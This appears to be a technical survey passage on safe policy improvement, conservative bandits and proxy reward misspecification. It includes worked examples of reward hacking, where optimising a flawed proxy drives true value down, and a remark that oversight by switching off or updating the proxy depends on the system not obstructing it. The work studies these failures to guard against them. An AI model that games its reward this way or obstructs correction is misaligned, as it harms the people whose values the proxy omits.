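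The main test was a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent tries to reach the opposite corner but often slips sideways. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records, trained a policy on each, and measured the average return of the worst 1% of policies. Ordinary learning from the estimated environment improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large sets of records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and a lucky outcome made them look excellent. With SPIBB, even the worst 1% of policies did about as well as the baseline or better, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded journeys. Pure pessimism, which maximises the worst-case return without using a baseline, did worse than ordinary learning. The learner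 stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal.

How much performance the guarantee sacrifices depends on the quality of the baseline. On randomly generated environments with a poor baseline, almost any change was an improvement, so ordinary learning was safe and also better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious when there were few records. With a very good baseline, every method except SPIBB failed on the worst 1% of runs.

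Two extensions make the rule easier to use. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a limit on total risk, so the learner may change the probability of any action, but by less where the data are thinner. The proven bound is looser, but Simão and colleagues report that the method safely finds better policies. Simão and colleagues also address the case where the baseline is not written down, as with hospital records that show what doctors did but not the rule they followed. One can estimate the baseline from the frequencies in the records, and the guarantee against the true baseline still holds, with a larger ζ and δ.

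### How much data the guarantee needs

On the 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between about 5 and 20. With a threshold of 20, δ = 0.05 and the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the first term of the formula for ζ is 128. Every policy on this grid has a return between 0 and 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the policies that did so well in the experiment. To bring the term down to 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 33 million. At realistic amounts of data, the experiments are good evidence that copying the baseline works, but the proof gives no useful support.

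The 2^S inside the logarithm is part of the problem because it makes the required data grow in proportion to the number of states. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses a later form of the threshold with S² in place of 2^S. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, this lowers the requirement by a factor of about 30.

The same paper reduces the data needed further by pooling records. If one component of a robot can fail in many situations, always with the same probability, the learner can use records from all of them to estimate that probability. In a grid world and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. A separate step, which rules out actions that no optimal policy would take, gave about the same reduction in a taxi simulation. However, with pooling, a misleading set of records distorts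 many estimates at once, and in the worst of the 1,024 runs the new policy was further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. These losses were all within the permitted slack, but the slack was very wide. For a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it was 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at a threshold of 1,000.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise SPIBB for assuming that the baseline is safe, since it falls back on the baseline whenever data are short. They add a list of states that the system must avoid. From the records, the learner calculates the worst plausible probability that an action will end in one of these states, and it removes actions with too high a probability from both the baseline and the new policy. With SPIBB's count thresholds set at only 3 to 7, this worked better than plain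 SPIBB on small sets of records. In a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with this filter were better than the average run without it. The improvement comes from extra information, because somebody has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

All these theorems apply to environments small enough to list state by state. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove similar results for neural networks that learn while they act. The baseline is the network's own current policy, and each update has to stay within a set distance of it. On 57 Atari games, the method matched or beat strong standard algorithms. But the guarantee compares each new policy only with the one before it, not with a fixed system that people know and trust, and the small losses permitted at each update could add up.

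### Staying close to the baseline while learning

A conservative bandit algorithm has no old records to rely on, so it has to pay for its trials as it goes. In the version by Wu and colleagues, there are K alternatives besides a default arm with mean reward μ0, and after every round the learner's total expected reward must be at least a share 1 − α of what the default would have earned by then. The difference between the two is the budget:

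budget after t rounds = (sum of the mean rewards of the arms chosen so far) − (1 − α)·t·μ0.

If μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An unknown arm may be worth 0, so trying it once could use up 0.45. Nine rounds with the default therefore build up enough budget for one trial.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, like an ordinary UCB algorithm. It then calculates what the budget would be after playing that arm, using the lower confidence bounds of all the alternatives tried so far. If the budget would not be negative, it plays the arm. Otherwise, it plays the default. As the algorithm learns that an alternative is good, that arm's lower bound rises, and the budget grows even when the algorithm doesn't play the default.

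A simpler plan would be to save first and explore later. Suppose an ordinary algorithm has a worst-case regret of 500 over the whole period. To be sure of covering this at 0.05 a round, the learner would have to play the default for the first 10,000 rounds. The regret bound for this plan is the ordinary bound divided by αμ0, which in this case means multiplied by 20. For Conservative UCB, the bound is of order

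√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0),

where L grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds n. The first term is the ordinary regret of UCB, and the second is the price of safety. When n grows a hundredfold, the first term grows about tenfold and the second hardly at all.

The guarantee adds a separate term to the regret bound because the learner needs the default only to make up for trials of worse arms, and it makes few of those. The usual argument for UCB shows that the learner picks an arm with gap Δ at most about 4L/Δ² times, so that arm uses up at most on the order of L/Δ of the budget. Each default round puts back αμ0, so dividing the total over all arms by αμ0 gives the largest number of default rounds. Each default round adds regret equal to the default's gap, so the guarantee adds little regret when the default is nearly optimal. If the learner has to estimate μ0, one constant in the bound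 rises from 6 to 7.

No algorithm can do much better. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the requirement must, on some problem, have a regret of at least

max{ K/(51.5·αμ0), √(Kn)/7.2 }.

This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from constants and the factor L. It also holds for algorithms that must meet the requirement only at the end of the last round. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and μ0 = 0.5, the safety term is the larger term in the lower bound only if α is below about 0.006. In simulations with the same number of arms and α = 0.1, Conservative UCB did worse than UCB at first and almost as well in the long run.

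The second term comes from a trade-off between regret and the loss against the default. If a learner could see the rewards of all arms in every round, it could keep its loss against the default constant with almost no increase in its regret. A bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so it has to risk losses to learn about the others. Lattimore worked out in 2015 which combinations of loss and regret are possible. In the settings that Wu and colleagues use, the product of the limits on the two is nK, up to constants. With 10,000 rounds and four alternatives, a learner can keep both at around 200, or reduce its loss against the default to 20 and accept a regret of 2,000. The same rule explains how much regret the guarantee adds. The permitted loss over n rounds is αμ0n, and dividing nK by this gives K/(αμ0). A company that allows a fixed percentage of its revenue to be lost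 therefore permits a larger total loss as the experiment goes on, while one that allows only a fixed sum for the whole experiment has to accept regret that grows in proportion to n.

The guarantee adds more regret when an adversary sets the rewards. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for this case in which the extra regret grows with 1/(αμ0)², and they leave open whether this growth is necessary. The extra regret can be smaller when trying one action also provides information about others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies such problems, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The baseline can be a whole policy, such as a company's rule for showing different adverts to different customers. In the paper's bound, the extra regret from the guarantee does not grow with the number of rounds.

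A limit on the running total still permits very bad single rounds. Suppose the four-action system learns from the true reward, knows that no action is worth less than −2, and uses α = 0.1. Each round with the baseline adds 0.054 to the budget, so after 47 such rounds the learner can choose D outright without breaking the limit. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) instead require the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Their learner explores by making small random changes to the baseline's action, and it works on many related tasks at once to make up for the slower exploration. With 100 tasks and 100 features that reduce to two common factors, its regret bound is of order 14√n, compared with 10,000√n for learning each task separately, leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof assumes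 that the features of the chosen actions are normally distributed, which they acknowledge is restrictive once the learner starts choosing actions deliberately. This limit would stop the four-action system from choosing D outright, but it applies to the expected reward, so the system could still choose D in 2% of cases and follow the baseline in the rest.

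## What is left of each guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Both guarantees hold only for the reward used in the proof. In the four-action example, UCB1 keeps its proxy regret low by picking D more than 8,700 times in 10,000 rounds. Each of those picks earns 2.8 less true reward than B, so the true regret is above 24,000. A policy that always chooses D also passes a held-out test with about 1,300 records. It gains 0.453 in proxy reward but loses 2.538 in true reward.

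More data makes this worse. With few records of D, both the held-out test and baseline bootstrapping keep D at the baseline's rate of 1%. With a dataset of somewhat more than 5,000 records and a threshold of 50, bootstrapping switches to always choosing D. Uncertainty about D's proxy reward had kept the learner from choosing D more often. More records of the proxy remove that uncertainty but don't correct the error in the proxy.

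A proof about the true reward therefore needs an assumption about how far the proxy can be from it.

### A proxy that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε for every state and action. A return is a weighted average of rewards, so the proxy return and the true return of any policy also differ by at most ε. An improvement over the baseline is the difference between two returns, each of which may be off by ε. Therefore

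true improvement ≥ proxy improvement − 2ε.

For regret, let π* be the best policy under the true reward. Its true return is at most ε above its proxy return, which cannot exceed the highest proxy return of any policy. The true return of the learner's policy is at least its proxy return minus ε. Subtracting one from the other gives

true regret ≤ proxy regret + 2ε.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses the same argument for estimated rewards. If a learner knows every action's reward to within δ and picks the action with the highest estimate, that action's true reward is within 2δ of the best.

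Under this assumption the two guarantees lose the same amount. If the example had only actions A, B and C, ε would be 0.1, and a learner that settled on B would have a true regret of at most 0.2. Adding D raises ε to 3 and the bound to 6, which is useless because no policy in the example has a true regret above 2.8. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the assumption because they find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

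### A proxy that is nearly right where the baseline goes

A proxy is more likely to be accurate for behaviour people have already seen. Let ε now be the average size of the error, weighted by how often the baseline visits each state and action. In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.069. The error of 3 on D contributes only 0.03 because its weight is 0.01.

A new policy may go more often to places where the proxy is wrong. Its coverage, C, is the largest factor by which it visits any state and action more often than the baseline does. Always choosing B has a coverage of 1/0.30, or 3.33, and always choosing D has a coverage of 100. The proof rewrites an average over the new policy's behaviour as a reweighted average over the baseline's, a step that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call a change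 of measure:

error in the return of π ≤ Σ μ_π · |error| = Σ μ_π0 · (μ_π / μ_π0) · |error| ≤ C · ε,

where the sums run over all states and actions. The baseline's own return is off by at most ε, so

true improvement ≥ proxy improvement − (1 + C) · ε.

Regret compares the new policy with the true optimum instead of the baseline. The proxy may underrate the true optimum by up to C* · ε, where C* is the optimum's own coverage. Hence

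true regret ≤ proxy regret + (C + C*) · ε.

The table applies both results to the example, where the true optimum is always to choose B, so C* is 3.33.

| Policy | Improvement, proven | Improvement, actual | Regret, proven | Regret, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | at least −0.146 | 0.262 | at most 0.76 | 0 |
| Always D | at least −6.52 | −2.538 | at most 7.13 | 2.8 |

A designer can calculate C, or estimate it in a simulator, because both the new policy and the baseline are available, but nobody can calculate C* while the true reward is hidden, because the best policy is unknown. In the identity from the first section, the improvement over the baseline compares two known policies, so its bound carries over to the true reward, weakened by an amount the designer can calculate. The room for improvement, however, depends on what the unknown best policy would earn.

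Suppose action E exists, with a true reward of 3.338, but the baseline never chooses it. Then C* is infinite, and the regret bound for always choosing B guarantees nothing. The bound on B's improvement doesn't change, and it shouldn't, because an action that neither policy takes makes nobody worse off. If the new policy chose E, its coverage would be infinite, and the improvement bound would guarantee nothing either. As Liu, Sun and Zheng point out, data about the baseline put no limit on how bad an action might be if the baseline never takes it.

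A known maximum reward can replace C*. If no true reward exceeds 1, always choosing B has a true return of at least 0.7 − 3.33 × 0.069, or 0.47, so its regret is at most 0.53. But the maximum has to come from knowledge of the problem, and setting it too high weakens the bound.

Part of the slack in the table comes from differences in scale and offset between the proxy and the true reward, which don't affect the learner's choices. For A, B and C, the true reward is 1.5 times the proxy minus 0.25, so the proxy correctly ranks all policies that avoid D. Rescaling the proxy by this formula leaves the learner's choices unchanged but reduces the average error to 0.0325, all of it from D. The theorem then guarantees that always choosing B gains at least 0.089. For always choosing D, the bound becomes −2.60, close to the actual gain of −2.538.

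The designer also has to estimate ε, for example by asking people to rate a sample of the baseline's decisions. If they rate 100 decisions, there is a 37% chance that none of them is D. The rescaled proxy would then match every rating, and a designer who took ε to be zero would certify a gain of 0.68 for always choosing D. A sound estimate of ε has to allow for rare actions that the sample missed, and multiplying that estimate by a coverage of 100 will usually leave no gain to certify.

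### Low error in training and high regret in use

Developers often learn the proxy from data, for instance by training a reward model on human ratings, and then check its average error on fresh examples from the same source. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still produce a high-regret policy. They call this an error-regret mismatch. It happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from the distribution on which the developers measured the error.

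The transfer result for average errors shows how both statements can be true. If each action makes up at least a share m of the data, no policy in the example has a coverage above 1/m, and

true regret ≤ proxy regret + 2ε/m.

The last term is negligible if ε is small enough for a given m, but it becomes enormous if m shrinks while ε stays fixed. Suppose a reward model is exact for A, B and C but gives D a score of 1.0, and D makes up one in 30,000 of the training examples. The average error is 0.0001, which looks excellent, yet the policy it scores highest always chooses D. Guaranteeing a true regret below 0.1 with such data would require an average error below about 0.0000017. The dangerous distributions are therefore those in which some bad option is very rare, as it tends to be in records of a system that works well.

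Fluri and colleagues also consider regularised training, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, and prove that similar problems persist. This penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from a reward model trained on human judgements. A later section covers how far limiting the distance from the baseline can help.

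### Almost every proxy can be hacked

One alternative to measuring errors is to look for a proxy that never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable. A constant reward qualifies, since it ranks no policy above another. They prove that if the learner may use any policy, every other unhackable proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

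This is because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy gives every action some probability, we can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction. Unless the proxy and true returns rise in exactly the same directions, some shift raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from B to D raises the proxy return by 0.003 and lowers the true return by 0.028.

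Without D, the proxy in the example would be unhackable, but only because an exact formula links it to the true reward. If B were worth 0.81 instead of 0.8, a policy that chose B 49.5% of the time and C otherwise would have a proxy return of 0.498 and a true return of 0.502, while always choosing A would return 0.5 under both rewards. The two rewards would then count as hackable, even though choosing A over the mixed policy, as the proxy recommends, lowers the true return by only 0.002.

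Restricting the learner to nearly optimal policies does not help, since the theorem applies to any set of policies with some volume. But Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list of policies allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two higher, although they are together worth only 2.5. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the finite-list theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The same paper shows that a wrong model of the environment also almost always reverses the ranking of some policies. In that case, even restricting the learner to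 a finite list may not prevent the reversal.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also counts policies with low proxy return and high true return, which a learner is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control and in an Atari game. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five cases, abruptly in four of them. In one of the cases where it did not fall, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was points. Larger networks survived longer and so collected more points.

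### What later definitions changed

Laidlaw and colleagues consider Skalse's condition too strict to describe the proxies that designers use. They require only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In the four-action example the correlation is 0.23, so the proxy qualifies. Always choosing D earns less true reward than the base policy, so they would call it reward hacking.

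A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out a disaster. If the baseline never chose D, the correlation would be exactly 1, but D would still have the highest proxy reward. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking, although the two rewards were strongly correlated in most of their tests. The definition identifies hacking by its result, and a guarantee against it also needs a limit on how far the new policy departs from the baseline.

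Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that neither approach measures how bad the result is. Knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't tell us whether the policy it produces is beneficial or harmful. A single base policy gives a threshold but no scale, so a policy that does slightly worse than it counts the same as a ruinous one. And if the base policy is very good, a policy that does worse may still be better than having no system at all.

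Their own definition uses two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world whose state is drawn at random at every step. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is at most

baseline value − η · (baseline value − orthogonal value),

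with η between 0 and 1. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline value, whereas one that undoes everything people have built falls to the orthogonal value. In their small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value 0, so a performance of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. The argument that such a drop deserves the name is informal and relies on the computer game Minecraft, where a random arrangement of blocks would contain none of the city that a player had built. The scale is also hard to apply to a real system, because it requires an average over everything the true reward might be.

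### A wrong model of a reward that the learner can see

Bandit theorists use "misspecification" for a different kind of error. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and the learner assumes that its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. This lets it estimate the rewards of actions it has never tried. The model is misspecified if every weighted sum is off by at least ε for some action. The learner still observes the true reward of every action it takes, with some noise.

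Lattimore and colleagues prove that an algorithm which gradually eliminates poor actions has, over n rounds, a regret of order

√(dn) + ε · n · √d,

leaving out logarithms. The first term is the ordinary price of learning. The second grows in proportion to n, so the average loss per round never falls to zero. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) calls it the price of misspecification and reports a matching lower bound. The second term becomes the larger one after about 1/ε² rounds. With an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds, and with 100 features the lasting loss is then about 0.1 per round.

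The loss exceeds ε because the learner extrapolates from a few actions to many. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, Lattimore and colleagues' result implies that about 630 well-chosen, noiseless trials are enough to find an action within roughly 0.3 of the best, however many actions there are. For some sets of features, finding an action within slightly more than 0.01 of the best would take over 100,000 trials. They contrast this with ordinary prediction, where the test examples come from the same source as the training data and the √d factor does not appear. A learner that searches for the best action tends to pick actions whose rewards its model overestimates, so its largest errors matter more than its average error.

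A wrong model and a wrong objective can both cause regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but they call for different remedies. A learner with a wrong model can drop it and treat each action as a separate arm. UCB1's bound then applies again, but the learner has to try every action. In the four-action example, a learner that observes the true reward rarely picks D. A better model of the proxy would not help a learner that observes only the proxy, because its records contain no information about the harm that D does.

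The regret guarantee also depends on which actions the model is wrong about. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) assume that the error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of the amount by which that action falls short of the best. The error can therefore be large for bad actions but must be zero for the best one. If ρ is small enough, standard linear algorithms again have a regret of order √n.

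The same condition would make a proxy safe to optimise. No overrated action could then overtake the best one, and a short calculation gives

true regret ≤ proxy regret / (1 − ρ)

for any ρ below 1. In the example, the rescaled proxy meets the condition for A, B and C. It fails for D, which it overrates by 3.25 although D is only 2.8 worse than B. The condition is hard to check for a hidden reward, since it refers to the value of the unknown best action, as C* does.

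When the objective is wrong, the remedy is to get information about the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first train a policy on a flawed proxy. People then compare its behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, and the algorithm learns a correction to the proxy from their preferences before the process repeats. Where the proxy's ranking conflicts with these preferences, the algorithm tends to lower the score of the behaviour people disliked instead of raising the score of the one they preferred, because most known cases of reward hacking come from behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. In the four-action example, people would prefer A or B to D. Once the correction had brought D's score below 0.7, the learner would switch to B.

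One version of this method has a proven bound on true regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preferences. Comparisons with the reference policy are not always enough for such a bound. They would correct the proxy's error about D, but they would give no information about action E if the proxy underrated it and the reference policy never chose it, because learning about E requires trying it. The algorithm therefore keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal. When comparing its current policy with the reference policy would give too little information, it asks people to compare the two policies in this set that differ most.

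## How does each measure describe a catastrophe caused by an omitted value?

A proxy can go wrong by leaving out something people care about. In the four-action example, the proxy counts clicks and ignores how cheated people feel after clicking on D. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when such an omission makes optimisation harmful. It compares the outcome with the world before the system started, so its theorems concern losses against a baseline. The theorems also apply to regret, because their main condition ensures that the possible improvement is finite.

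### Attributes, resources and floors

In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, each measuring an attribute that people want more of. Utility, which takes the place of the true reward, rises whenever any attribute rises. Raising any attribute uses up more of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

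Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers' proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality.

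The figures below come from this model, with a floor of zero for every attribute and a start of (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order just given. Suppose the system raises the two mentioned attributes equally and lowers the other two equally.

| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7), the start | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the end | 14.14 | 14.14 |

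The best possible utility is 20, so the final state has a regret of 5.86 and a loss of 1.86 relative to the start. The system passes through the best state on the way there, and the whole loss comes from the last 0.14 of a proxy gain of 12.14. By then, giving up the last unit of diversity frees hardly any resources, but the system does it because the proxy doesn't include diversity.

Omitting a value does not always cause harm. If the proxy also mentioned diversity, the system would end with 5.77 of each mentioned attribute and no well-being. Utility would be 17.32, which is 2.68 below the best but 1.32 above the start.

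### When every incomplete proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem applies to any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for any optimisation algorithm and any starting point.

The theorem requires a condition called compactness. For every level of utility, the states that reach that level within the resource limit must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or make the world worse than that level. The condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that a further unit of resources adds less utility the more of the attribute there already is.

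The proof considers all feasible states with at least the chosen utility. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can still raise the proxy by slightly lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one, provided that the floor allows it. The proxy's maximum is therefore higher than its value in any state with at least the chosen utility, so a system that approaches this maximum must eventually fall below that utility.

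*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where compactness fails. The sum of two attributes, x and y, can be at most 5, and utility is x + 2y. Swapping a unit of x for a unit of y always raises utility by 1, and one can keep swapping forever without running out of resources. Optimizing a proxy that includes only y does no harm here, because trading x for y also raises utility.

In the recommender with additive utility, a floor of zero keeps utility from becoming negative. If utility is instead the sum of the natural logarithms of the attributes, halving any attribute always lowers utility by the same amount, and utility can fall without limit as the floor approaches zero. Compactness holds if each attribute is measured by its logarithm. This utility is 3.89 at the start and 6.44 at the best state. The table shows the result of optimising revenue and engagement quality for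 three floors.

| Floor | Final utility | Loss against the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.69 | 4.59 | 7.13 |
| 0.001 | −9.90 | 13.80 | 16.34 |
| 0.000001 | −23.72 | 27.61 | 30.16 |

### Finite and infinite room for improvement

In every row, regret exceeds the loss by about 2.55, which is the room for improvement at the start. The identity linking the two measures shows that this difference doesn't depend on the floor. As the floor falls, both measures grow without limit, so they describe the same catastrophe with a fixed offset. More generally, a continuous utility function has a largest value on a compact (closed and bounded) set, so the room for improvement is finite from any start.

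Regret stops being informative when the possible improvement is unlimited. In Neth's example with x + 2y and no floors, every state can be improved by any amount, so every state has infinite regret. This includes the state people already live in, so leaving the world alone has infinite regret even though it harms nobody.

A small regret always rules out a large loss, but a large regret proves harm only if it exceeds the room for improvement, which is usually unknown. Marklund and colleagues note that Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and the worst possible value. In the logarithmic recommender, lowering the floor from 0.001 to a millionth doubles the loss against the start but raises this ratio only from 0.48 to 0.49, because the worst possible state gets worse too.

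Neth calls the regret from optimising a proxy "ideal proxy loss" and the loss against the status quo "actual proxy loss". In another of Neth's examples, the two attributes are happiness and beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. If both attributes start at 2, optimising the proxy raises utility from 4 to 4.25. If both start at 3, optimisation leads to the same final state, which is now a loss of 1.75 against the status quo. The regret is 2.40 in both cases.

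Neth uses the first of these starts to criticise the main theorem. The theorem shows only that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then always causes regret.
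- Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the status quo. Optimising the proxy then always ends in a loss against the status quo.

Neither condition requires utility to be unbounded. Actual Balance is the stricter one, and harm can occur without it. In the additive recommender, Actual Balance fails because a world with no well-being could still have a utility of 17.32, but optimising the two-attribute proxy leaves utility below its starting value of 16. In the logarithmic version with a floor of 0.001, the condition holds because the best state without well-being has a utility of −1.65. All these results describe the end of the optimisation process, not how quickly the world reaches it.

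### The remedies and what they guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then study several remedies, under compactness and some further assumptions about diminishing returns. Each remedy has a different guarantee.

One remedy is to forbid the system to change any attribute the proxy omits. The proxy is then the true utility function with those attributes frozen at their starting values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The outcome cannot be worse than the start, but the gain may be small. In the additive recommender, it is zero when diversity and well-being are frozen at 7, because only 2 of the 100 units of resources are left for revenue and engagement quality, and the starting state already divides them optimally. A proxy that mentioned revenue and diversity would instead move both to 5 and raise utility from 16 to 18. The main difficulty is that, in practice, the designer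 has to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

Another approach lets the designer watch the world and change the proxy, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. A designer who knows nothing about how the system raises its proxy can't rule out that it will destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. This guarantees exactly the baseline, and the regret is all the improvement that was possible, which is 4 in the additive recommender.

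A better guarantee requires assuming that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as needed to raise the mentioned ones. The designer calculates each attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the utility gained from spending one more unit of resources on it. If the proxy mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small increase in the proxy also increases utility. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement quality start with sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two with 0.07, so the proxy that mentions revenue and engagement quality is the right one at first, although it eventually does harm.

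The designer has to update the proxy as the sensitivities change, which guarantees steady improvement until the most sensitive attributes are tied and the proxy can't include them all. If the system takes resources only from diversity, that happens at (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where utility is 19.37. The guarantee also requires that the world change slowly enough for the designer to react and that the system not obstruct the updates.

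Combining the two ideas removes the remaining regret. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best state. In the recommender, it can take two steps. Trading diversity for revenue leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trading well-being for engagement quality leads to (5, 5, 5, 5).

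The table compares the outcomes for additive utility.

| Method | Final utility | Gain over the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy, no restriction | 14.14 | −1.86 | 5.86 |
| Unmentioned attributes frozen | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Switched off at once | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Proxy updated locally, taking only from diversity | 19.37 | 3.37 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The stronger guarantees require more knowledge of the true utility, while switching off requires none. Neth objects that the combined method requires the designer to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests stopping as soon as utility falls and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the damage appears late or has other possible causes. The result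 can also be slightly worse than the start, because utility may begin to fall immediately.

### Small errors with severe effects

A proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a very bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but weigh them differently. If the feasible states are bounded, then for each feasible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy leads to it or arbitrarily close to it. In the additive recommender, the worst of these states is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A proxy that weighs ad revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other three attributes leads to a utility of 10.3, which is 5.7 below the start. This loss is three times the loss from leaving out diversity and well-being.

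Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are exactly right about almost every state. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough always brings human value down to its lowest possible level. If values run from 0 to 1 and people give no state a 1, a proxy can be catastrophic while being wrong about only one state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The proxy assigns the right value to three of them, but it assigns a 1 to the setting that makes two trains crash. If people give some states a 1, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those and about one more.

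With continuously many states, even a very strict test fails to rule out some catastrophic proxies. Suppose a test draws states at random from a continuous distribution and accepts a proxy if it has only a small probability of differing from human values by more than a small tolerance. A proxy that matches the true values except for a thin spike at the worst state will pass if the spike is thin enough, and strong optimisation will find the spike. This is an extreme form of the mismatch between average error and regret that Fluri and colleagues describe.

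The more often such proxies arise in practice, the more these results should worry a designer. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked proxy is "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not address how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce.

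They also define partial catastrophes, in which optimising a proxy brings human value down to η or below. A proxy that causes one has a regret of at least the best value minus η, but the definition does not depend on a starting point. At the railway junction, a setting that merely delays one train has a value of 0.4, and the best setting has a value of 0.9. A proxy that leads to the delay is 0.4-catastrophic, even if the railway's current practice is no better.

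Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an error that arises more naturally. People often approve of a situation because it leads to something good, and a reward model may conclude that the situation is good in itself. Their example has three states:

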